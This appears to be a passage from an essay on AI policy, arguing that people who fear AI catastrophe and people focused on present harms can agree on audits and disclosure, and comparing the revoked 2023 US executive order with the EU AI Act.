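A political coalition needs less agreement than a research programme. People who expect AI to cause human extinction and people who call that a fantasy can both vote for compulsory outside audits. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement, meaning that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. A rule that makes companies show that their models are safe suits such a coalition particularly well, because nobody has to agree beforehand on how likely a catastrophe is. If the danger is imaginary, a company should find it fairly easy to show that its model can't cause a catastrophe. Critics can object that proving a negative is never easy, and that large companies can afford the paperwork better than small ones.

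Some campaigners argue that both groups of harms arise because a few companies make decisions that affect everyone and answer to almost nobody. On this view, the two communities share an opponent as well as a list of measures. They can unite behind audits and disclosure, but licensing divides them because it gives those few companies even more power. Strict competition law could reduce this conflict, though breaking up the licensed companies would also defeat part of the licences' purpose.

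President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the largest American attempt at a combined approach, and it included much of what both communities had asked for. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. It also directed agencies to prevent algorithmic discrimination in housing and federal benefits, and to develop guidance on labelling synthetic content.

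President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This ended its provisions for both aims, including the reporting duties that had nothing to do with diversity or misinformation. Combining the two aims had attracted broad support from people who worried about AI, but it also gave opponents of either aim a reason to revoke the entire order.

The order's legal form mattered at least as much as its combination of the two aims, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. The AI Act also combined the two aims, but it is legislation, so changing it required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. They delayed the high-risk rules but kept them in the Act. The delay mainly harms people whom a hiring or credit program wrongly rejects before December 2027.
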